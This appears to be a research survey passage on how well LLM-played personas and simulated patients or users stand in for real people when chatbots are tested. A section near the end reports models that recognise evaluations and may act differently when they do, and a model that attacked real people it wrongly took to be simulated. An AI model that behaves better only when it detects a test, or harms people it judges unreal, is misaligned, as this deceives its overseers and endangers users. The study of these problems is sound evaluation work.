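Simulated patients allow a closer comparison with actors. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) simulates emergency patients based on 170 real hospital records. Each patient has a 24-item profile covering symptoms, medical history and social circumstances. The researchers combined six personalities, three levels of English, and good or poor memory to make 36 variations, then added a highly confused patient as the 37th.

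To check whether the simulated patients stuck to the facts in their profiles, Kyung and colleagues had one model play a doctor and interview them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the profile items related to each informative sentence in the patients' answers and judged whether they supported or contradicted it. With Llama 3.3 70B playing the patients, 1,623 of 1,654 such sentences (98%) agreed with the profile. Some of the 31 contradictions were debatable, such as calling a symptom sudden when it had begun abruptly two weeks earlier.

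Tamblyn's actors averaged 90% to 93%, but that score includes physical signs, their weakest area, which a text-only patient does not have to show. Kyung and colleagues also checked facts only with calm patients who had intermediate English and good memories, so their 98% may not hold when the model also has to play a forgetful patient. *VeriSim* (2026) warns that a model told to have a poor memory may invent a history that contradicts the record.

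About 39% of the informative sentences contained details missing from the profile. Clinicians rated these additions 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility. Plausible additions do little harm in a test of diagnosis, but in a test of model values, the detail missing from the profile may be what the patient wants.

Four clinicians also interviewed 108 of the patients and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4 on six criteria, including realism and usefulness for teaching. The clinicians had seen each persona's description beforehand, so they mostly judged whether the patient matched it.

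Actors' scripts also specify what to hold back until somebody asks. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the two most common problems with LLM patients. According to *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), PatientSim's patients often give enough detail for a diagnosis, and clinicians found a vaguer version more realistic. A persona that volunteers everything makes a chatbot look better at asking questions than it is, as the talkative actors in Tamblyn's study may have done for students.

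To limit oversharing, the system in *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, uses one component to choose which facts from the case a question calls for and another to put them into words. The researchers also built a benchmark from real conversations between actors and students, with eight criteria set by experts, to compare LLM patients directly with human ones. In a four-week study, students who trained with the system learned about as much as students who trained with actors. This supports using LLM patients for teaching, but it doesn't show that they behave like real patients, because students can learn to take a history from an unrealistic one.

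### Drift within a conversation

A persona can start out accurate and then change. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in three ways, using a model as the judge. The main one is the share of the persona's lines that fit its description:

prompt-to-line consistency = lines that fit the description / all lines

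Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that don't contradict anything the persona said earlier. For the remaining measure, the judge uses the conversation so far to answer questions about the persona, such as whether she likes crowds, and compares the answers with the description.

A model's scores for self-consistency and for fit to its assigned persona can differ widely. When the small model Gemma 2 2B played mental-health patients, 98% of its lines were consistent with what it had already said, but only 67% fitted the description. Its errors seemed systematic, so a developer who checked the transcript only for contradictions would have missed them.

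Models can begin to drift from an assigned persona quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kenneth Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. That model is long out of date, but current ones drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Each model played a student with moderate or severe attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models that had not seen the persona description rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. A change in the total score from the first rating indicated drift.

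Asking the persona about itself would not have been an adequate check. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that models kept answering in character when questioned directly, while their spontaneous behaviour moved away from the persona. A model playing the widow might still say that she goes to church every day, but no longer bring up her faith when the chatbot suggests stopping treatment.

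One likely cause of drift is that the persona description gets diluted as the conversation grows. A language model produces each word from a weighted mix of the text so far, and the weights add up to one. If every word had equal weight, a 150-word description would have 60% of the total after one 100-word message, but only 5% after 28. Real weights are uneven, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

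Training is another likely cause. Developers reward models for being helpful and agreeable, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* discusses the idea that a model left without a human partner settles into the character its training reinforced most. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients with depression who are "instantly cured" after a few turns with a therapist. A model playing the widow could likewise find peace after two sympathetic replies and give the chatbot an undeserved high rating.

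Models can also move away from the assistant's manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a pattern of internal activity that indicates how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant character. Qwen 3 32B, acting as an ordinary assistant, stayed in character in conversations about coding or writing but moved well away from it in those about emotional problems or philosophy. In the end-of-life test, both the chatbot and the persona might therefore drift, and either could cause a low rating.

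### Reminders and retraining

Repeating the description is the obvious remedy for drift. Leins and colleagues repeated it up to five times per conversation, which cut the rate of drift by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character cut it by 22% to 27%. Giving reminders on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had changed made no clear difference. Each reminder applied to only one reply, so dilution could still be a major cause of drift despite the modest effect.

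Specific instructions did much better. In one version, a separate model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and generated instructions on which behaviours the persona should show more or less. This cut the rate of drift by 87%, but that figure overstates the benefit because the instructions targeted the same 18 ratings used to measure success. The method also used the persona's behaviour in its first four turns as the target, so it would preserve any mistake made at the start. Abshire's team gave actors similarly specific feedback, but checked them against the script.

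Researchers can also retrain the model. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many conversations and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They based the reward for each line on the judge's verdict on whether it fitted the description. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 37.6% for mental-health patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for open-ended conversation, and stayed high in longer dialogues. They trained only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the human raters who checked the judge agreed with one another only about 70% of the time.

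Fine-tuning on records of real people speaking can also help, though less reliably. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic meetings, measured how much a classifier's ability to tell the speakers apart changed. Fine-tuning reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080, and the fine-tuned models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons.

A perfectly steady persona may still be unrealistic. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that their method may penalise justified changes. If the widow's persona never wavers, however good the chatbot's explanation, the developer won't learn whether the chatbot can help someone reconsider. An actor's script can specify which replies should move the patient, as the daughter's script did in the intensive care trial, and a persona's description could do the same.

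### Roles that training works against

Most of the models Kyung and colleagues tested could play a straightforward patient but had trouble with some difficult ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each portrayal from 1 to 4, and its scores for personality agreed closely with clinicians' scores.

| Model playing the patient | Neutral | Distrustful | Impatient | Highly confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.00 | 1.71 | 2.18 | 3.50 |
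| GPT-4o mini | 4.00 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.00 | 2.71 | 3.29 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.41 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.76 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Kyung and colleagues suggest that training models to be safe, accurate and helpful may limit how well they play such people. The effect is not inevitable. The two larger Llama models have the same developer and size, but only the newer one played distrust well. A high score does not guarantee realism. One clinician found some of the irritable patients so extreme that, in practice, they would probably have left.

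Newer models have similar gaps. In the MatrAIx trials, Opus 4.8 could be rude in a survey ("Hey, you forgot the attachment. Again."), but none of its five impolite personas was rude in the desktop application. GPT-5.6-sol did not ramble in any of the 20 trials that called for it, and inviting it to elaborate made its answers only slightly longer. Many real patients take a while to reach their question, so a chatbot that responds well when GPT-5.6-sol plays a patient might not respond well to real ones.

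Models also have trouble playing people who know less than they do. Leins and colleagues cite research in which models did well on test questions even when told to be struggling students, and interviews in which teachers found simulated students' language too complex throughout. The widow may not know what happens to the body when dialysis stops. If the model playing her writes as though she does, the conversation can't test whether the chatbot would detect the gap and explain.

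A test's result can change when a persona model plays difficult people as easy ones. When a model acted as the doctor for PatientSim's patients, its five suggested diagnoses included the right one for 71% of neutral patients, 65% of distrustful ones, 59% of impatient ones and 38% of those who played down their symptoms. Each figure comes from only about 20 cases, but a persona model that played impatient patients as neutral would probably make the doctor look better than it was.

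### A thousand personas with one error

Actors also play some roles badly, but they tend to make different mistakes, even when the same person trained them, as in Tamblyn's study. When a thousand personas run on one model, that model produces all their answers, however much their descriptions differ, so if it cannot play a distrustful patient, every distrustful patient on the panel will be too trusting.

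Suppose the model makes every persona 10 points too favourable to the chatbot, and individual ratings vary around that level with a standard deviation of 40 points. The typical error in the average of N ratings is then:

typical error = √(10² + 40²/N)

The typical error is about 16 points with 10 personas and 10.1 with 1,000, and even a million personas would not bring it below 10. If ten actors give 100 ratings each, and each actor has a separate bias, typically 10 points in either direction, their biases partly cancel out and the typical error is √(10²/10 + 40²/1,000), or about 3.4 points. Actors can also share an error, if the script is wrong or the trainer misreads it, and hiring more actors would not remove that error.

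Li and colleagues' results suggest that persona models can err by far more than 10 points. The researchers gave three models the same personas, about 1,000 for each task.

| Share of personas that | GPT 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a paid plan on a product page | 75.8% | 23.2% | 93.9% |
| Hesitated, or worse, at a new price | 98.3% | 27.0% | 83.3% |
| Would not go on using a chatbot | 18.5% | 14.5% | 71.9% |

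Each figure has a sampling error of at most about three points either way. Whatever share of real people like these would choose the paid plan, at least one of the models is wrong by 35 points or more. Across 88 survey answers and other recorded choices, the typical agreement between two models playing the same persona was no better than chance. The age results suggest that some descriptions never reached the models, which would explain part of the disagreement. The descriptions did matter when they were directly relevant to the task. In the chatbot test, all three models put personas with four different levels of trust in the same order.

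Li and colleagues advise developers to check important findings with more than one persona model, including at least one that differs from the model behind the chatbot. Otherwise, a persona may approve of an answer only because it resembles the one the persona would have given. They did not measure how large this effect is.

Using several models, like hiring several actors, can reduce the errors that differ between them, but it doesn't reduce the errors the models share. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol come from different companies, and both had trouble being rude or writing badly on purpose. If every available model makes the widow more courteous than real patients are, averaging across models will leave her too courteous. The developer would have to measure that error with a calibration sample of real patients.

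## Whether role-played conversations resemble real ones

An actor who follows the script perfectly, or a persona that never drifts from its description, may still talk in a way that no real patient would. Checking this requires comparing role-played conversations with real ones. Studies that score how well students and doctors perform have mostly found little difference between sessions with actors and sessions with patients, but studies of the conversations themselves have found many differences.

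### Comparing performance with actors and with patients

Sanson-Fisher and Poole (1980) tested whether medical students show actors as much empathy as they show patients. Forty second-year students each recorded two interviews. Ten met real patients both times, ten met actors both times, and twenty met one of each, half starting with the actor. Trained raters scored the tapes on a nine-point empathy scale. Scores for the two kinds of interview did not differ significantly, and the students could not tell actors from patients.

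Two things can differ even when a study finds "no significant difference" between them. The study had 40 interviews of each kind. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the interviews were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two averages would be 1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/40), or about 0.66 points. Even if the averages had been identical, students might really have been up to two-thirds of a point warmer towards patients than towards actors. A smaller study would have had a wider margin and been even less likely to find a difference. To show that actors are close enough to patients, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference would be harmless, then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

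Sanson-Fisher and Poole limited their conclusion to empathy and to second-year students. That was sensible, because these students have met few patients to compare an actor with.

In *A comparison of resident performance on real and simulated patients*, Norman, Tugwell and Feightner (1982) thought that researchers had not yet properly tested whether doctors perform the same way with a simulated patient as with a real one who has a similar problem. They built their own comparison around four real patients with chronic, stable findings. Stability matters because a patient whose condition changes between visits gives each doctor a different test. But requiring it excludes people who are newly ill or getting worse, and four patients cannot represent patients in general, however many doctors examine them.

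Bokken, Rethans and colleagues (2010), in *Instructiveness of real patients and simulated patients in undergraduate medical education*, randomly assigned 163 first-year students to meet a real patient (61 students) or an actor playing one (102). Both groups found the meeting highly instructive. Students considered real patients more authentic but less helpful for practising communication, partly because the actors gave more specific feedback and knew more about the purpose of the consultation. The ratings measure how much students felt they learned, so they are weak evidence of how closely the actors resembled real patients. However, an actor who knows what the student is supposed to practise differs from most patients in that respect.

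In *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction*, Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on communication training and found two studies that directly compared real and simulated patients. Neither found a significant difference, though one relied on students' reports of their own skills. In another study in the review, students said that actors, unlike real patients, needed constant prompting to give information. Some noticed the element of performance in meetings with actors only after they had dealt with real patients. Pilnick and colleagues warn that a simulation can have the same clinical content as a real consultation without posing the same conversational difficulties.

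### What recordings of talk show

*Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play* (Atkins, 2018) compared 50 role-played encounters from a UK examination for general practitioners with 37 real consultations in London. It combined word counts with conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe recordings, including pauses and overlaps, and study what each speaker's turn does. Seven of the ten most common word sequences in the examination were versions of "tell me a bit more about", a phrase doctors hardly ever used in the real consultations.

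Real patients kept talking, so their doctors rarely had to ask for more. In one examination case, by contrast, the actor says that her sister's baby has cystic fibrosis and that she wonders whether her own children will get it. The script for her opening ends there, so the candidate has to ask for more. Across all the cases, actors' answers to the doctor's opening question lasted 11.1 seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds for real patients in an earlier study that Atkins cites. One woman in the London recordings described her exhaustion, dizziness and bullying at work for well over a minute. After saying "morning", her doctor only nodded and offered her a box of tissues.

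When candidates asked actors for more, they usually got a few halting lines and moved on to yes-or-no questions. Candidates did 68% of the talking, compared with 61% for doctors in real consultations. This is not true of every simulation. In a study of undergraduate examinations, the actors talked more than the students.

Candidates also spoke for the examiner's benefit. Where a real doctor said "mhm", successful candidates tended to express sympathy before asking for more. One candidate answered the cystic fibrosis question with "sure, sure", then asked when the woman had found out. The conversation stalled, and he apologised to the actor. He failed the case, and the examiners faulted him for insensitivity to the patient's feelings. Examiners also complained about stock phrases, but passing candidates used slightly more of them than failing candidates.

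Atkins does not claim that such phrases caused candidates to pass. With the candidate who failed, the actor also paused and nodded after her first line, apparently inviting a reply. She had not done this with two candidates who passed. The examination differed from the real consultations in other ways, including the patients' problems and its ten-minute limit, so acting cannot explain every difference between them.

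Stokoe (2013), in *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk*, found a similar pattern in recordings of real and training interviews by British police. Officers opened both kinds with broadly the same steps, such as identifying everyone present, but in training they took some of those steps more elaborately and added others that never occurred in real interviews. In examples from Stokoe that Atkins reports, officers in training interviews introduced themselves with "my name is" instead of "I am", then asked to use the suspect's first name. Training materials recommend building rapport, and assessors can give credit only for rapport-building they can see, so an officer could score well for behaviour that may never appear at work.

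Actors playing patients behave differently from real patients even before the professional has done much. White and Casey (2016), in *Understanding Differences between Actual and Simulated Surgical Consultations*, found that the two groups differed in how they presented their problems to surgeons, managed the move to the medical history, and accounted for the visit. One likely reason is that a real patient has to show that her problem deserves a surgeon's time, while an actor is there because a trainer hired her.

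These findings are compatible with those of Sanson-Fisher and Poole. A rater can give two interviews the same mark for empathy even if one patient volunteers a long story and the other needs constant prompting. Whether this difference matters depends on what is being tested. An actor who opens with two lines cannot show whether the doctor would have let a talkative patient finish, and a persona that states the widow's question in two sentences cannot show whether the chatbot would notice her faith if it were mentioned in the middle of a long message about her daughter, her tiredness and the drive to the dialysis clinic.

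### Actors whom clinicians do not expect

Researchers who send unannounced actors to clinicians want to know how often the clinicians detect them, because clinicians may behave differently when they know they are being assessed. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found three reports that gave detection rates, all about 3%. University educators had trained the experienced actors in these reports to follow a published protocol, so the rate shows what well-prepared actors can achieve.

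A low detection rate can also reflect a weak way of measuring detection. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, the Chinese study of online doctors, reported a rate of zero because no doctor voiced any suspicion. But a doctor who suspects a patient of acting has little reason to say so. The pharmacy study *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices* used a better method. The researchers asked pharmacists to telephone whenever they suspected a visit and give the date, time and drug dispensed, which let the researchers tell correct guesses from false alarms. They planned to exclude any visit that a pharmacist had detected, because suspicion might have changed the pharmacist's behaviour.

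Excluding visits in which the doctor suspected an actor protects the main result, but it also removes the visits that could show whether suspicion changes behaviour. A detection rate can't show this either, though it limits how much suspicion could have distorted a study. Suppose doctors normally treat a case correctly 50% of the time, and always do so when they suspect an actor. If 3% of them are suspicious, the measured rate will be 0.97 × 50% + 0.03 × 100%, or 51.5%, which is close to the true 50%. If another 17% are suspicious but don't say so, the measured rate will be 60%.

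Doctors rarely detect the actors, but this is only modest evidence that actors resemble patients. Doctors mostly see real patients and have no reason to suspect the next one, so an actor just has to avoid seeming very odd. For *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, a study in Pakistan, researchers selected 23 members of the public and avoided professional performers, partly to make the visits more realistic. When actors arrive unannounced, no examiner influences the doctor, but the actors still follow a script, often with a fixed opening statement.

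### Simulated users compared with people

Researchers have recently made similar comparisons for simulated users. Much of this work uses τ-bench, which tests how well AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) handle customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

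In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent. Here are some of the differences between the people and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
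| Contained polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switched to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To score the resemblance on each feature, Zhou and colleagues used a measure that is 100 when the two rates are equal:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller rate / (human rate + simulator rate)

GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0), or about 48, for politeness and about 7 for short messages. The researchers averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour, then combined the averages into an index with measures of how closely the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings matched those in real conversations. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 on this index when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Since the behavioural scores compare group averages, a simulator could do well on them even if all its customers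 talked alike.

Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulators. A person might say only that her name is Sarah and she needs help with a return, leaving the agent to ask for the rest. A simulator often gives a full name, email address, order number and date in its first message. When something went wrong, people complained more, while simulators politely tried another route.

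A simulator could match the human success rate without behaving like a real person. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. One sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. When the researchers rewrote one model's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, some features of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial of 50 tasks.

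The study compared models with people who were also role-playing. These were online workers who had each received a card describing a customer and that customer's problem, and they had no personal stake in the outcome. Some may have kept their messages short to finish sooner, and real customers with money to lose might be angrier. The models tested are also well behind today's best. However, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike as simulators, so newer ones may not have closed the gap.

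Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks with people as with simulated users. They ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with simulated users and chose 18 spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent always failed to tasks it always completed, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50%. Its average with participants in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

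Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. The researchers ran each task five times with simulated users, and an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The same simulated users might therefore have done better in another set of runs. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap on tasks of medium difficulty, where it could more easily have either raised or lowered the results.

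Simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. One set of simulated users cannot match both groups. Averaged over difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users did not reveal the difference in success rates between the groups, which would matter to someone testing a chatbot for elderly patients.

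Simulated users can also mislead a developer about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of those with people. People misunderstood the task, left something out or followed only some of the instructions more often than simulated users did. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy, but many customers might benefit more from an agent that checked what they meant.

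Both studies found that simulated users were much more polite than real people, but they differed on message length. Zhou's team found that simulators wrote far fewer short messages than people, while Seshadri's team found similar numbers of words per message.

An agent can succeed in a test even when the simulated user doesn't follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checked simulated users on the same family of tests and found that they broke their instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

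Minwoo Kang (not the Kang who proved when personas can stand in for a population) argues in his dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), that much of the reported failure comes from telling an assistant model to play a user. Developers train assistants to be clear and helpful, which suppresses the vagueness and variety of real users. He proposes using base models, which are trained only to continue text written by huge numbers of people, and giving each one a long first-person life story. In his experiments, base models predicted what people said in conversations better than assistants did, and their language was more varied.

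However, a base model may not carry out a task reliably, so Kang proposes pairing one with an assistant model that supervises it. If that works, developers could get more lifelike conversation while keeping control of the script.

### When the chatbot changes who the widow is

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a persona can seem to be a different person depending on which version of a chatbot it talks to. This could be a problem for developers comparing two versions, who may not mind overly polite personas as long as they are equally polite to both.

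In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other speaks in generalities. The man's description doesn't include his fitness level. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please.

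In the end-of-life test, suppose one version of the chatbot explains the effects of stopping dialysis in clinical language and the other uses plain words. The description of the widow leaves out her former job. When the chatbot uses clinical language, the model playing her often writes her replies as though she used to be a nurse. Suppose also that former nurses would rate either version 80 out of 100, and everyone else would rate either version 60.

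| | Clinical version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Personas that become former nurses | 50% | 10% |
| Average rating | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 | 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62 |

The clinical version wins by eight points, although no widow in the example prefers it. This is confounding, in which a difference between the groups passes for an effect of the thing under test. The average rating of version *a* is:

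average rating = Σ (rating that people of type x give version a) × (share of type x among those who meet version a)

In a randomised trial with real patients, the share of former nurses differs between the groups only by chance, because a chatbot cannot change a person's past job. With personas, the share can depend on the version. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how language models learn. In human-written text, people who talk to technical coaches are more often athletes, so a model that continues such text sensibly will make the man an athlete.

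This differs from the kind of drift in which a persona departs from its description. The widowed former nurse is still 82, is still on dialysis and still goes to church every day, so checking her against her description would turn up no errors.

To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the persona about something the chatbot could not have changed. Statisticians call this a negative control. The developer could ask each widow about her former job after the conversation and compare the answers:

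difference = ½ × Σ |share giving answer z after version 1 − share giving answer z after version 2|

Here the difference is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.1| + |0.5 − 0.9|), or 0.4. It would be 0 if the answers matched exactly and 1 if they did not overlap at all. With few conversations, chance alone will keep it above 0.

The researchers tried this with six models. In one experiment, simulated respondents read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In two others, they discussed a book or a film with an agent instructed to speak well or badly of it. Afterwards, the researchers asked them about attributes such as citizenship, race and political party. The answers differed substantially between conditions, although those from two of the smaller models differed very little in the film experiment. Race is a better control than political party, because a leading statement might change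 how a real person describes her politics but should not change her race.

Adding missing details to the description can help. Lin and colleagues ask the persona for a detail after each version, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the description for both versions and restart the conversations. Over several rounds, this reduced the differences for many models, but not for all. Details closely related to the topic worked best. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status made the problem worse for several models before other details improved it, so a longer biography is not automatically safer. The developer using the widow persona should start with details that could affect her reaction to the advice, such as her medical knowledge and what she has already decided about dialysis.

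### When the model notices the test

Role-play also differs from ordinary use if the chatbot detects it. Doctors rarely suspect an unannounced actor posing as a patient, but a chatbot may have plenty of clues. A simulated user who is unusually polite and gives all the facts in the first message is easier to help, and could also be easier to recognise.

Advanced models increasingly recognise tests, and this sometimes affects what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which its newest models recognised tests more often than their recent predecessors. The post criticises the company for not reporting how much recognition changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Outside testers may also find the problem harder to study. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026)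 reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitoring usually includes reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If that reasoning becomes less informative, a developer will find it harder to tell whether the chatbot took the widow for a persona.

Recognition weakens the inference from a test to ordinary use because the test then measures a mixture of two kinds of behaviour:

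test score = q × (score when the model recognises a test) + (1 − q) × (score when it does not)

Suppose a chatbot respects a widow's faith in 95% of the conversations it recognises as tests, and in 60% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its score will be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. But it will respect patients' faith only 60% of the time, because it takes them to be real. If the next version recognises 90% of the tests and is otherwise identical, its score will rise to 91.5%, although it will treat patients no differently.

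Recognising a test does no harm if the chatbot behaves the same way regardless, a property Cheema calls evaluation invariance. A developer could check for this by comparing the conversations the chatbot recognised as tests with those it did not, but the two sets may differ in other ways. For example, if the most obvious tests are also the easiest, the chatbot will do better on them even if recognition has no effect. The developer would need to vary the clues that a conversation is a test while keeping the widow's question and circumstances the same.

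Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that had attacked real people during a security test, and found that it often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. A chatbot could likewise mistake a real patient for a persona and harm her, even if it behaves well towards people it believes are real.

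## Whether persona answers match the values of real groups

A persona that talks nothing like a patient could still give the ratings patients would give, which would be enough for many evaluations. But persona answers can match human answers in four ways, and a set of answers that matches in one way may not match in the others.

In this invented example, ten patients and ten personas built to represent them rate a chatbot's advice from 1 to 5, once for respect towards their faith and once for clarity.

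| Patient | Respect: patient | Respect: persona | Clarity: patient | Clarity: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| J | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Patients and personas have the same average answer, 3, on both questions, but the patients' answers vary more. Patients use the whole scale, with a standard deviation of 1.41, while no persona gives a 1 or a 5, and the personas' standard deviation is 0.63. A developer who surveyed only the personas would not learn that two patients found the advice as disrespectful as the scale allows.

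The personas get the relation between answers wrong too. The patients' ratings for respect and clarity have a correlation of 0, but every persona gives the same rating for both (a correlation of 1), so the developer might conclude that clearer advice would also feel more respectful. The personas also don't match individual patients. On each question, a persona's rating differs from its own patient's by 1.2 points on average, and the developer would do equally well by guessing 3 for everyone.

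A developer may need only the averages to choose one version of a chatbot for all patients, but finding out whether the advice deeply offends a few people also requires the spread.

### Averages, and what a description adds to them

Models playing personas do best at matching people's average answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared personas with 1,728 real people on 133 survey questions. Questions that drew higher average answers from people also tended to draw higher ones from the personas, with a correlation of 0.77. But the averages differed by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, which is too much for a developer who wants to know what share of patients approve.

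Asking a model for the probability of each answer reproduces a group's survey responses better than collecting one answer per persona. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on the American General Social Survey and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. They measured the distance between simulated and real answer distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). On the American survey, the distance was 0.06 to 0.09 when the model picked one answer for each persona, and 0.01 to 0.02 when it estimated the probability of every answer.

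It is less clear that describing a person helps. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) used World Values Survey records from about 2,350 Americans to test two models on 31 of the survey's questions. Each model answered once with no description and once with up to eight facts about the respondent, such as age, income and religion. The test covered more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

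| Share of answers matching the real person's | No description | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would score 27.3%. Adding a persona did not significantly change either model's score. The largest changes tended to be in small groups. With Qwen3-4B, the match fell from 40.9% to 38.3% for 27 Buddhists and rose from 32.8% to 37.1% for 15 Orthodox Christians, though groups this small could vary that much by chance. Both models are small, and one dates from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about what the best models can do with a persona description.

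Chen and colleagues compared stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table matched 58.9% of people's answers. No model beat the table, but a simple regression on the same demographics matched 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table matched 38.8%, while models that picked a single answer matched 17% to 25%.

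The scoring exaggerates the gap on the World Values Survey, because many of its questions use a ten-point scale and a near miss counts as a failure. On average, the best model was off by 1.83 points and the table by 1.74. The table also had the advantage of being built from real answers to the same questions, which a developer with a new question wouldn't have. When those answers are available, using these personas to predict individuals adds nothing.

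### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Researchers who warn about flattening say that simulated members of a group are too similar. Others find that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Both can happen at once. Suppose 60% of religious patients and 40% of secular patients would approve of an answer. If a model always gives each group's most likely answer, every religious persona approves and every secular one disapproves. Disagreement within the groups disappears, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 100. If the groups are equally large, the overall approval rate is still correct, at 50%.

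This strategy also matches more individual patients, 60% compared with the 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) that personas would match if they reproduced the 60–40 split at random. A developer who selects personas for their accuracy on individuals may therefore select the ones whose answers vary least.

Ahn and colleagues found that personas' answers varied less than people's answers in three of four datasets. For the typical question, the standard deviation of the personas' answers was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human figure in those three. It was 99% in the fourth, which consisted of GPT-3 answers that Argyle's team had published.

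To measure exaggeration between groups, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

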